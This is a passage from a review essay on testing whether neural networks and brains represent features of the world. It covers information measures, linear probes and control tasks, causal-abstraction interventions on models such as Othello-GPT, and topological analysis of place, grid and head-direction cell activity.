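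To measure how much each node mixed the features, the researchers added up the smaller score from every pair of features. A node with 0.2 bits about direction, 0.3 about size and 0.5 about position gets 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.7. A node that carries information about only one feature gets zero. A similar sum shows how much each feature is spread over different nodes. By both measures, information was most concentrated in the Markov brains and least concentrated in the plain recurrent networks. When the researchers replaced some sensor readings with random ones, the Markov brains were the most robust and the plain recurrent networks the least.

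Hintze and colleagues conclude that smeared information makes a network vulnerable to noise, but their evidence is rather weak. They fitted their trend line to only three points, one average for each network type, and the types also differ in wiring and arithmetic. They evolved all the networks and acknowledge that networks trained by gradient descent, the usual method, might store information differently.

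Smearing also depends on treating the node as the natural unit. A network could encode size along one direction in its state space and position along another, with each direction combining all ten nodes. It would look thoroughly smeared, even though a researcher who knew the directions could read each feature separately. *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations* instead uses partial information decomposition, an extension of information theory, to distinguish information that a single neuron provides from information that several neurons duplicate or provide only jointly. Bohm and colleagues doubt the foundations of this approach because its definition of information isn't additive.

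### Choosing what counts as the environment

All these scores depend on what the experimenters include in E. The block world has 1,600 possible states, or nearly 11 bits, which Marstaller and colleagues reduced to four bits. They acknowledge that this choice reflects their own bias and underestimates the information available to the agents. For instance, if an agent kept track of the block's height, R might not reflect that at all.

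A more detailed E would not remove the problem. Suppose E recorded which of the 80 trials was under way and how many steps had passed. The agents are deterministic, so E would determine every internal state, and R would equal H(M|S), the variety in the internal states that the sensors leave unexplained. All that variety would count as information about the world, even if it came from activity that had no effect. To be useful, E has to leave out some details, and the researcher has to decide which.

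More bits are also not necessarily better. *When Does Less Information Pay?* (2026) gives an example with four states of the world, 00, 01, 10 and 11. Suppose they are equally likely and an agent needs to know the first digit. An internal state that separates 00 and 01 from 10 and 11 carries 1 bit and always gives the right answer. Another that identifies 01 and 11 exactly but doesn't distinguish 00 from 10 carries 1.5 bits and leaves the agent guessing half the time. R would rank the second higher if the agent's sensors were blank and E covered all four states.

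Pohl, Barack and colleagues (2026) distinguish whether a neural response is sensitive to a feature, specific to it, invariant to other features, and functional, meaning that later processes in the brain use it. R measures sensitivity, after subtracting what the sensors provide. So a node with a high score for size could respond just as strongly to direction, and the agent might not use it for anything.

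Albantakis (2017) makes this last point about R in *A Tale of Two Animats*, noting that neither R nor a decoder captures whether the information plays any causal role in behaviour. Researchers need interventions to test whether an agent uses the information. In *When is an action caused from within?*, Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019) traced the causes of each action back through the networks of similar simulated agents. Internal nodes accounted for a larger share of the direct causes in agents that had evolved with one sensor than in those with two. This fits the idea that agents with poorer senses rely more on memory, but the analysis measures causes rather than what the internal states are about.

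### Information for an observer

Albantakis's deeper objection would hold even if every bit of R affected behaviour. R is a correlation between internal states and features an observer selected, so she calls it extrinsic information. R is meaningful to the investigator, but it does not show that the information means anything to the agent.

Her alternative is intrinsic information, which concerns how parts of a system constrain one another. For example, a logic gate might switch on only if both its inputs were on. If the gate is on, only one of the four possible input states could have preceded it, and if it is off, three could have. A researcher measures this constraint by comparing the system's possible past and future states with and without knowledge of the gate's current state. The calculation makes no reference to blocks, junctions or anything else outside the system.

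Albantakis draws on integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness that starts from information of this kind. She compares two Markov brains that both catch and avoid blocks perfectly. In one, signals run only from sensors to motors, while in the other, two internal nodes also influence each other. According to the theory, only the second brain contains a unified system with its own perspective, and R has no term for this difference.

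Researchers from both approaches worked together early on. Hintze and Adami wrote *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats* (2014) with Albantakis and other colleagues. The paper contrasts extrinsic measures with intrinsic ones, and they found that agents developed more integrated internal structure in tasks that required more memory. Intrinsic information still depends on the researcher's choices. *Measuring integrated information from the decoding perspective* (2015) points out that an outside observer can calculate it, but must first specify how likely each past state was. Albantakis treats all past states as equally likely.

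The objection correctly limits what R can establish, but R is still useful for some purposes. Any calculation of what a state conveys about the block has to include the block. Intrinsic information avoids this only by leaving the referent out. *Shannon information and integrated information* (2024) holds that an experience of a house on fire has a similar meaning whether a person sees, imagines or dreams it. Marstaller and colleagues explicitly exclude information about imagined worlds from R.

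Mayner, Juel and Tononi (2024), in *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching*, try to reconnect the two. They treat a stimulus as a trigger for an internal state, whose meaning comes from the system's own connections. They then measure the extent to which the stimulus triggered the state. Suppose a state occurs with probability 1/8 across all possible stimuli, but 1/2 after one particular stimulus. That stimulus makes the state four times as likely, which is 2 bits out of a possible 3, so the triggering coefficient is 2/3. The calculation needs no list of features like left and right. Mayner and colleagues expect the states of a well-adapted brain to match relevant features of the environment, but warn that the match will generally not be straightforward.

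### Recent versions of the idea

The evolved agents had no more than about 16 nodes, and results from them say little about the networks people use today. Recent work has kept the idea of separating internal information from what is currently observable, while changing what the information has to be about. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) proposes measuring

I(M; Z|H)

where M is the system's current internal state, Z consists of future conditions that matter for its goals or survival, and H is a history that need not contain everything the system has learned. This addresses the problem of irrelevant bits, but somebody still has to specify the goals.

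*The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) applies a related idea to models that predict how software will respond to a user's actions. Two identical screens can behave differently because of something that happened earlier, such as what the user last copied. The paper's predictive state includes only information from the history that affects what the software does next. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) calculates how much an agent's whole policy, its rule for choosing actions, reveals about the environment in which that policy is best. This calculation can show that success requires information about the world, but it doesn't locate that information in any internal state.

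For a trained transformer, R is zero for every possible E if S is the whole text the model has received. The residual stream is a function of that text, so M adds nothing once S is known, just as for the camera. I(M; Z|H) would also be zero if H contained the complete input. What the model learned in training doesn't raise the score, because the weights are the same on every run and a constant carries no mutual information. A researcher could get a positive score by defining S as the latest token alone. R would then measure what the stream at that position retains from earlier tokens, but it would also count plain copies of those tokens.

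## Testing a proposed representation by decoding and intervention

Researchers usually test whether a transformer represents a variable in two stages. They first train a probe to read the variable from the residual stream, which shows that the information is usable. They then edit the stream and check whether the model's output changes as it should if the model uses that information.

### How a probe works

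Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model distinguishes nouns from verbs. They take sentences with a grammatical tag on every word, run them through the model and record the residual stream at each word after, say, layer 10. They then train a probe to predict each word's tag from its recorded vector. The probe is a table of weights with one row for each tag. To score a tag, it multiplies each number in the vector by the matching weight in that tag's row and adds up the results. The probe's prediction is the tag with the highest score. The researcher fits the weights on most of the recordings, leaving the model unchanged, and measures the probe's accuracy on the rest.

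Each row of weights in a linear probe is a direction in the model's state space, so a successful probe provides a candidate for the direction that carries the variable it decodes. Researchers also use non-linear probes, usually small neural networks with a hidden layer.

A probe can score well for reasons that have little to do with the model's own processing. A powerful probe may compute the variable itself. Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* gives an extreme example for a model that receives the moves of a board game. The "probe" could be a second, stronger model that extracts the moves and computes the board from scratch. The variable may also be easy to read from the input before the model has processed it.

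Even if a model computes the variable that a probe decodes, its later layers may not use it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, describe an internal state with two parts, where later layers use only the second. A probe would score perfectly on a variable in the first part, but that variable would have no effect on the output. They think this could easily happen in practice, because a state with enough dimensions is likely to have some linear map to some simple aspect of the world.

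### Control tasks and floors

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check on powerful probes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). The researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag, then relabels all the sentences with these tags. For example, every occurrence of "walk" might be tagged as an adverb. The tags follow no rule of grammar, so the probe has to learn them word by word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

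A probe that gets 97% of the real tags and 72% of the random ones right has a selectivity of 25 points. Another probe might get 98% and 93%, which makes it more accurate but much less selective. Hewitt and Liang found that, on grammatical tagging, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* interprets low selectivity as a reason to question what the probe has used, not as evidence that the model lacks the property.

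A model's states usually identify the word, and the word determines its random tag in a control task. The states therefore usually contain information about the tags, contrary to the assumption behind control tasks. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a new kind of probe that scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. By this measure it was the least selective of the probes compared, although another experiment in the same paper suggested the opposite.

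More recent control tasks target a specific shortcut a probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether patching in a state from a model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed. Patching in states from earlier in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes did better than their controls. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored an average of 0.284 higher for one model and 0.263 higher for another.

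For variables that are easy to read from the input, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares the probe with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is how well some simple description of the input predicts the variable, and the ceiling is how well the full input could predict it. The useful number is the share of the gap that the probe recovers:

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg applied this to published probes for the coordinates of named places. For places around the world, short letter combinations from the names alone explained 61% of the variation in the coordinates. The probes explained 63–77% of the remaining variation, so the model had added information beyond the spelling of the names. For places in New York City, the letter combinations explained 33% of the variation and the published probes explained 22% and 36%, so those probes give no good reason to think the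 model has a map of the city.

Changing the test data can make a probe's success much more informative. For statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, the wording predicted truth with 0.97–0.99 accuracy, so a truth probe could hardly do better. But when researchers trained a probe on these statements and tested it on Spanish–English translations, it scored 0.97, while a classifier that used only the wording was at chance.

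Neither check shows whether the model uses what the probe reads. For that, researchers have to intervene.

### Swapping a state between two runs

Researchers could push a state along the probe's direction and see what happens. Causal abstraction is more demanding because they must write down an algorithm the network might be following and predict the exact result of each edit.

Take a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. One possible algorithm is

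S = x + y

output = S + z

where S is the first partial sum. To test it, the researcher chooses two inputs. The base is 1, 2, 3, for which the network normally gives 6, and the source is 4, 5, 6, for which it gives 15. They run the network on the source and record the part of its internal state that they think holds S, which should be 9. They then run it on the base, replace the same part of the state with the recorded one, and let the network finish. The algorithm with S swapped in the same way gives 9 + 3, so the network should output 12. If it still gives 6, the later layers probably ignore that part of the state. An output of 15 would suggest that the part carries the whole answer.

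A single 12 is weak evidence, though, because a network that added y and z first would also give 12, as 1 + 11. This happens because each source number is 3 more than the matching base number, so swapping the sum of any two adds 6. With 4, 7, 9 as the source, swapping x + y gives 14 and swapping y + z gives 17. Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these tests in which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

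The researcher also has to find S, which may be spread across several neurons. Suppose one neuron's activity is 2S + z and another's is S + 2z, and the next layer adds the two and divides by 3. The base gives activities of 9 and 9, and the source gives 24 and 21. If the researcher replaces only the first neuron's base activity with its source activity, the network outputs 11. Replacing only the second neuron's activity gives 10. An alignment map lets the researcher replace S alone by converting the neurons' activities into new coordinates and back again. Here the right map gives S and z, which are 3 and 3 for the base and 9 and 6 for the source. Replacing the base's S with the source's gives 9 and 3. The map converts these back into activities of 21 and 15, and the network outputs 12.

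*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers can learn such a map from examples. The usual method, distributed alignment search, keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the map by gradient descent until swaps in the network produce the outputs the algorithm predicts. The researcher then measures interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs. The training rewards only matching outputs, so it doesn't check how the map achieves the match.

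S is a step in a calculation and doesn't have to stand for anything outside the network. This test can therefore show what a state does before anyone decides what it refers to, but someone still has to propose the variable.

### Othello-GPT and the choice of labels

The best-known case of a wrongly chosen variable involves Othello-GPT, a small eight-layer transformer that Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained on records of the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations*. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. The model learned to predict a legal next move from lists of moves, such as A4 or H6, with no other information about the board or the rules.

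After training on 20 million randomly generated games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. When the researchers retrained the model without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, its error rate on games it had not seen was still only 0.02%, so it had not simply memorised games.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. The best linear probe was wrong 20.4% of the time, not much better than the 26.7% for an untrained network. About 46% of squares are empty on average over a full game, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the other colours would be wrong about 27% of the time. Non-linear probes had error rates as low as 1.7% on the trained network, but did hardly any better than linear ones on the untrained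 network. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board non-linearly.

To test whether the model used the board decoded by the probe, researchers altered the model's internal states until the probe decoded a disc as the other colour. They then checked whether the model's predicted moves were legal on the altered board. A later comparison found an average of 0.12 errors per position with the edit, against 2.72 without it. The proposed representation therefore passed both the decoding and intervention tests.

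*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used the same network but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of by colour. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% for linear probes for colour.

The difference comes from how the two sets of labels are related. A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn. Computing the colour from whose disc it is and whose turn it is takes more than a weighted sum, but a small neural network can do it. The earlier non-linear probes were therefore probably doing part of the calculation.

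Nanda and colleagues also edited the model's representation of the board by adding a probe direction to the residual stream. This left an average of 0.10 errors when they changed a disc's owner and 0.02 when they erased a disc. On any one turn, changing a disc's colour also changes its owner. Changing a disc from black to white changes it from "mine" to "yours" on black's turn, and from "yours" to "mine" on white's turn. This explains how the original edits could succeed with colour labels, even though those labels were less suitable. But the direction for "mine" corresponds to black on one turn and white on the next, so a researcher looking for a direction with a fixed colour would miss it.

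Garg's floor supports the same conclusion. A classifier that was given who had placed each disc, but ignored all later colour changes, was right 80% of the time. The linear colour probe scored 74% in this comparison, so it gave no evidence that the model tracked those changes. The accuracy of the linear probe for "mine" and "yours" was 92% of the way from its floor to a perfect score.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) later extended the result to smaller networks. It reports that linear board representations appear even in models with one layer and one attention head. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes more broadly that a model's variables need not be the ones researchers expect.

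Othello-GPT probably uses both its board representation and shortcuts to choose moves. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the complete set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. But edits to the board representation still worked late in the game, with an average of about 0.11 errors.

### When the map does the work

The success of non-linear colour probes suggests that a powerful alignment map could cause similar trouble. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, with an unrestricted map, almost any algorithm for a task will pass the interchange test on any network that performs the task. The proof mainly assumes that each input produces a distinct state at every layer, and that for any required output, each layer has a state that produces it. A complicated enough map can then recover the inputs from the states, compute the algorithm's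 output after the swap, and supply a state that makes the network produce the same output.

Their experiments show that researchers can learn such maps. In one task, a network received four items and had to decide whether the first two matched, whether the last two matched, and whether those two answers were the same. Interchange accuracy fell in the third layer with linear maps but stayed close to perfect throughout with non-linear maps. Non-linear maps also reached over 80% accuracy on an untrained network with random weights.

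The same thing happened with language models. Sutter and colleagues used a task in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model should predict "Juana". They matched an algorithm for this task with perfect accuracy to untrained models from Pythia, a family of small language models. They could also match it to trained models too small to learn the task. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only on the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and their accuracy during training roughly followed the model's own.

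Researchers who allow non-linear maps therefore risk using a test that anything can pass, but forbidding these maps means assuming how networks store information. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

The obvious reply is to restrict the maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a non-linear causal variable in a pretrained large language model, although there were some in small recurrent networks. But it is still hard to choose the right restriction. Distributed alignment search traditionally uses rotations, which turn the axes of the state space without stretching it. A rotation cannot isolate S in the two neurons above, because S and z affect their activities along directions that are not at right angles, but a more general linear map can.

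General linear maps can also find variables that the network doesn't use. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine adding one neuron to a language model. It records the gender of the sentence's subject but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. The model already has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A map can combine the two into one coordinate. Swapping this coordinate between "the man" and "the woman" changes the verb from "is" to "are", as if the model had a rule that women take plural verbs.

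Features like this also occur in real models with no added neurons. For example, Llama 3.1 8B answers over 99% of two-digit additions correctly, and the proposed variable was whether the last digits produce a 1 to carry. For 27 + 64, removing the carry should change the answer from 91 to 81. Searching with rotations could not find a variable that had this effect, but searching with maps that added a linear adjustment to just two coordinates could. Yet deleting those two dimensions only lowered the model's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, so its addition barely depended on them. This is good evidence against the proposed variable, but not conclusive, because models can sometimes compensate for deleted parts.

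A better check is to move states around the two-dimensional plane and record the output at each point. For a genuine feature, such as whether a subject is singular, the original states already lie in the regions that produce the matching outputs. In the parasitic cases, the original states all lay in a region where the output stayed the same, and only the swap moved them into a region with a different output.

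Researchers can also require the map to generalise. The 2025 proof shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data. When Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on sentences with names absent from the training set, interchange accuracy was low. The test examples have to differ from the training examples in a way that would make memorisation fail, because the maps for untrained networks had already passed tests on randomly held-out examples.

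### More than one explanation

Even strict limits on the map may leave several explanations. Suppose the adding network keeps x, y and z in three separate neurons and adds them in a single step, without computing a partial sum. Rotating the first two axes can still give one coordinate proportional to x + y and another proportional to x − y. Swapping the x + y coordinate gives 12 for the original inputs and the right answer for every other pair. An equivalent rotation works for y + z. The algorithms that begin with x + y and y + z therefore both pass perfectly, although the network follows neither.

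Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, searched exhaustively for such alternatives. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that perfectly reproduced its behaviour on their own. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates, or more than 45,000 in total.

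They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network that matched them. They found 159 minimal mappings with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm. Most of these mappings are incompatible with each other, because they describe different calculations or place the same calculation in different neurons.

XOR has only four clean input combinations, so it rules out few explanations. Training the same network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations. But enlarging the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000.

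More recent studies also find several circuits in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the inputs while keeping the task fixed, in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The resulting circuits had different structures but were functionally interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven reasonable choices in the analysis and got circuits that were not interchangeable, which is more worrying because they can't all describe the same mechanism. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

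Choosing the smallest circuit that reproduces a network's behaviour does not always identify a single circuit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a simple example in which two internal nodes, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. The circuit containing only A reproduces the network's behaviour, and so does the circuit containing only B. Interventions on single nodes rule out both. If the input is 1 and a researcher sets A to 0, the full network still outputs 1 because of B, but the A-only circuit outputs 0. Only the circuit with both nodes gives the right answer for every such intervention.

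Some ambiguity may be harmless, since the same network can be described as logic gates or as the larger steps those gates carry out. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that interpretations can't be unique, because each depends on a chosen level of abstraction. But different levels of abstraction don't explain the XOR results, where Méloux and colleagues fixed the level and still found conflicting interpretations.

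One proposal is that researchers could accept several explanations if each predicts the network's behaviour or helps people control it. Physicists similarly accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. This standard is sensible for an engineer who wants to change what a model does, but less satisfying for someone who wants to know which internal state represents a variable, since two equally useful explanations may identify different neurons.

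### A definition with limits built in

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg build several of these limits into their definition of a world model. They start with a world W, which an observation process α turns into the network's input. The early layers, f₁, turn the input into an internal state. A world model M is a simplified description of the world that a function g can read from that state. For every condition w of the world, it requires

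φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

where φ is the function that simplifies the world directly. In Othello-GPT, w is a game in progress, α(w) is the list of moves, φ(w) is the board with each disc marked as mine or yours, and g is the linear probe. Both φ and g have to come from classes of simple functions chosen in advance. Otherwise g could do all the work, as an unrestricted alignment map can.

A world model counts as *learned* only if no equally simple function could read it from the input. Statistics about which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of geography, so Li and colleagues say that finding coordinates inside a language model doesn't show that the model learned them. Garg's comparison with place names partly answers this objection for the world map, but letter combinations are only one simple description of the input.

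They call a world model *emergent* if no equally simple function could read it from the output. A network trained to label reviews as favourable or unfavourable would almost have to carry that information internally, so finding it there would be unsurprising.

To be *causal*, the world model must also predict some varying aspect of the output, including after an intervention. Li and colleagues give the example of a 2017 network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One neuron tracked the writer's sentiment. When researchers fixed its value at zero, the network produced negative text, and when they fixed it at one, the text was positive. The neuron predicts the tone of the text, though it doesn't determine which character comes next. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone will find a world model that completely determines the output of a system like ChatGPT. They expect general-purpose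 systems to have, at most, local world models that apply in some contexts.

The definition still depends on what counts as simple. When W has no precise mathematical form, Li and colleagues suggest using descriptions that people can understand, a class they admit is vague. This class also excludes any variable people have no words for, even if a network uses it to track its surroundings accurately, because a researcher would have no φ for it.

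## Finding the structure of neural activity without choosing an external variable

A researcher with no variable in mind can start from the recordings of neural activity. Some patterns of activity resemble each other more than others, and some regularly follow others. The researcher can use these relations to work out how the patterns are organized before asking what the animal was doing. Rubin, Sheintuch and colleagues (2019) tried this on mice in *Revealing neural correlates of behavior without behavioral measurements*. They also filmed the mice so they could check afterwards what the patterns corresponded to.

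### Tuning relative to the network

A tuning curve shows how a neuron's activity varies with some external variable. For example, place cells are neurons in the hippocampus (a brain region involved in memory and navigation) that each fire mostly when the animal is in a particular spot, so a place cell's tuning curve peaks there. Researchers can draw this curve only if they think to measure position.

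Rubin and colleagues used the state of the network in place of position. Their mice ran back and forth along a 96-centimetre track to collect water at either end. A miniature microscope on each mouse's head recorded calcium signals, which rise when a neuron fires, from roughly 450 to 550 neurons in the hippocampus. The neurons' activity in each short interval gave one point in state space, so a session produced thousands of points.

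Structure is hard to see in 500 dimensions, so researchers usually reduce them to a few. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the points vary most and drops the others. It can extract only roughly linear structure (Mitchell-Heggs, Prado and colleagues, 2022, *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease*). Non-linear methods can follow a curved manifold because they often keep each point near its closest neighbours and ignore the distances between faraway points. Using a non-linear method called Laplacian eigenmaps, Rubin and colleagues found groups of points that PCA did not reveal.

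The points formed five dense clusters. The network moved between them in a repeating cycle, visiting one cluster twice and the others once. The cluster it visited twice contained two separate groups, one for each visit. The researchers then compared the clusters with the films. Two matched drinking at the left and right ends of the track, two matched turning round at each end, and the divided cluster matched running, with one group for each direction. A study of position alone would have missed the difference between drinking and turning in the same place.

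Within each running group, the points lay along a line, and the network moved along it in the same order on every run, so distance along the line could serve as a coordinate. A neuron's internal tuning curve is its activity at each point on that coordinate. For example, a neuron that fires mostly when the network is a third of the way along has a curve that peaks there. These curves were similar to the ordinary tuning curves for place, and the coordinate gave an accurate reconstruction of the mouse's position. The researchers only had to specify which end of the line matched which end of the track.

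### Trajectory phase

The hippocampus was a fairly safe test because researchers already knew it contained place cells. Rubin and colleagues also recorded from three mice on the same kind of track in the anterior cingulate cortex, a part of the prefrontal cortex where no variable is as well established as position is in the hippocampus. In this region, the network went through its cycle twice on each round trip, because drinking or turning produced the same state at both ends of the track.

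While the mice ran, activity in this area followed their distance from the start of the current run, whichever way they were going. A neuron might fire 20 centimetres after the mouse set off from the left end, and also 20 centimetres after it set off from the right. The researchers called this previously unknown variable trajectory phase. A decoder trained on runs in one direction could decode trajectory phase from runs in the other direction, but this failed in the hippocampus. Trajectory phase explained 67% of the variance in the neurons' activity, compared with 48% for time and 40% for speed and acceleration together.

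This example shows that the method can find a variable that a search through a fixed list would miss. The researchers still needed the films to name the variable, though. They accept that an internal coordinate may sometimes have no identifiable external counterpart, but argue that its structure and dynamics are still worth studying.

Rubin and colleagues also used the internal structure to decode one mouse's behaviour with another mouse's data. For a given network state in mouse 1, the decoder finds the state with the analogous place in mouse 2's structure, looks up where mouse 2 was at the time, and gives that as mouse 1's position. It accurately decoded position from activity in the hippocampus and head direction from activity in other areas, even though the two mice have no neurons in common. A similar decoder worked across days, although only 41–64% of the active cells overlapped, a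 turnover called representational drift. The procedure depends on individuals having similar structures, and they expect that it could fail on complex tasks that animals solve in different ways.

### Detecting a ring

Each head-direction cell fires when the animal's head points a particular way, wherever the animal is. Rubin and colleagues analyzed published recordings from two brain areas that contain such cells and found that the population's activity formed a ring, both while mice looked for food and during REM sleep. The same states recurred during sleep even though the mouse's heading was not changing. Using internal tuning curves calculated only from sleep, they could decode the awake mouse's heading, apart from an unknown rotation and reflection.

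Reducing data from hundreds of dimensions to two or three can distort its shape, so data that looks like a ring in a plot may not form one. Researchers therefore check with persistent homology, which counts holes in the data at every scale.

Four points lie on a circle of radius 1, at the top, bottom, left and right. A ball grows around each point, all at the same rate. Neighbouring points are √2, or about 1.41, apart, so when the balls reach that diameter, neighbours touch and form a closed loop with a hole in the middle. When the diameter reaches 2, the distance between opposite points, the balls all meet at the centre and fill the hole. The loop therefore lasts from a diameter of 1.41 to 2. With eight evenly spaced points, it would appear at 0.77 and still fill in at 2, so it would last roughly twice as long.

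Each hole's lifetime becomes a bar in a barcode. Noise tends to produce short bars, and researchers judge which bars are long enough to matter by comparing them with bars from shuffled data. A line gives one long bar for its single connected piece and none for holes. A ring gives one for the connected piece and one for the loop. A torus, the surface of a doughnut, gives four: one for the connected piece, one for the loop around the central hole, one for the loop around the tube, and one for the cavity inside.

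Four isolated points were enough to produce a loop, so a long bar does not show that the activity fills the whole ring. Hermansen, Klindt and Dunn (2024), in *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior*, also warn that the method is sensitive to outliers, parts of the state space the animal never visited, and recordings that mix several populations of neurons.

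### The torus in grid cells

A grid cell fires at many places in a room, which form a repeating hexagonal pattern. Grid cells belong to groups called modules, whose members share the same spacing between these places. If a rat walks exactly one spacing along either of two directions in the pattern, every cell in the module should return to its earlier level of activity. The population's state therefore repeats in two directions, much as a character in an old video game leaves one edge of the screen and comes back at the opposite edge. The states should then form a torus, a surface that joins up with itself in both directions.

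Testing this required far more cells than earlier studies had recorded. In *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022) used dense silicon probes to record 7,671 neurons in three rats, and identified six modules. They first analysed only the grid cells that did not also respond to head direction, which numbered between 65 and 149 in each module. They reduced each module's activity to six dimensions with PCA and applied persistent cohomology, which gives the same bars as persistent homology and can also assign coordinates on the loops. While the rats searched for food in an open box, all six modules showed the four long bars of a torus. Each bar was longer than any from 1,000 shuffled versions of the data.

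The torus also appeared when the rats ran on a raised track shaped like a wagon wheel, which distorted the hexagonal pattern. For five of the six modules, position on the torus predicted the cells' firing better than position in the room did in both settings. Some of this advantage is expected because the researchers calculated position on the torus from the activity of the same population.

Gardner and colleagues then recorded the rats asleep in a small box. Five modules kept their torus during REM sleep and four during slow-wave sleep. Cells' preferred positions on the torus differed by about 30° on average between waking and sleep, compared with 136° in shuffled data. One module had no torus in either stage of sleep. The researchers suggest that its 72 cells may have been too few, although another module kept its torus with 65. They also examined whether a mixture of cell types could explain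 why some modules had no torus during sleep.

These results depend partly on external variables, because Gardner and colleagues used head direction to decide which grid cells to include. Hermansen and colleagues instead grouped neurons only by how their activity rose and fell together. In one rat, they isolated a group of 75 cells with three loops in its barcode. One loop corresponded to head direction and the other two to position. They also found tori in mice that ran on a wheel with their heads held still, and most cells kept similar positions on the torus when the mice explored freely.

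Some of these mice ran along a virtual track on a screen. When the experimenters reduced the contrast of the image, the torus remained, but its points soon stopped lining up with places on the track. The alignment returned when they restored the contrast.

### A ring that comes apart from the animal's heading

Head-direction cells show a stronger separation. An animal can keep track of its heading by adding up its turns, which it senses with the inner ear, but small errors accumulate unless something corrects them. Asumbisa, Peyrache and Trenholm (2022), in *Flexible cue anchoring strategies enable stable head direction coding*, investigated which senses mice use to correct these errors. They recorded from a part of the thalamus with many head-direction cells while the mice explored a circular arena for ten minutes at a time.

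Mice that had gone blind by about a month old still had stable head-direction cells, and shaving their whiskers made almost no difference. But when the researchers took a blind mouse out, rotated the uncleaned floor and put the mouse back, its cells' preferred directions rotated with the floor, which suggested that the mouse was using smell. The researchers then destroyed the mice's olfactory neurons with a chemical, and the tuning disappeared. Sighted mice given the same treatment had normal tuning in the light but none in the dark.

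Someone using ordinary tuning curves would conclude that these cells had stopped carrying information about heading, and could not have identified them as head-direction cells. Asumbisa and colleagues identified them by the characteristic timing of each cell's own spikes, using a classifier trained on cells already labelled in other mice. They then examined the whole population's activity in nine mice that had no visual or olfactory cues.

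Persistent homology confirmed that the activity still formed a ring. Cells kept their positions relative to one another, so two that had fired for neighbouring directions still fired close together, but the ring's alignment with the room had changed. When the researchers drew a new tuning curve each time a mouse completed a full turn, about every 25 seconds, the cells were sharply tuned again. Their preferred directions drifted from one turn to the next, by similar amounts in all the cells recorded together. Because of this drift, averaging over ten minutes had shown no tuning.

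Activity on the ring still depended partly on the mouse's movements. It covered a smaller total angle than the head did, falling short mainly during fast turns. In some sessions, the speed of the drift also depended on how fast the mouse was turning. The system was probably still adding up turns but had nothing to correct its errors. Asumbisa and colleagues attribute the intact ring to an attractor network, in which connections between the cells keep their activity on the ring.

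The experiment shows that researchers can recognise a recurring internal state even after it stops corresponding to the world in its usual way. Suppose a point on the ring corresponds to north in the first minute and to east in the fifth. The same cells are active both times, and the neighbouring states are the same. A researcher who labelled the point "north" would be wrong by the fifth minute and could not detect the error from the ring alone.

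It is less clear what the drifting state represents, since the recordings fit two descriptions. If a state's function determines its content, as Thomson and Piccinini hold, the drifting state presumably still represents heading, but inaccurately. If its content is whatever it carries information about, it represents quite a lot about heading over 25 seconds but hardly anything over ten minutes.

### Which point is north?

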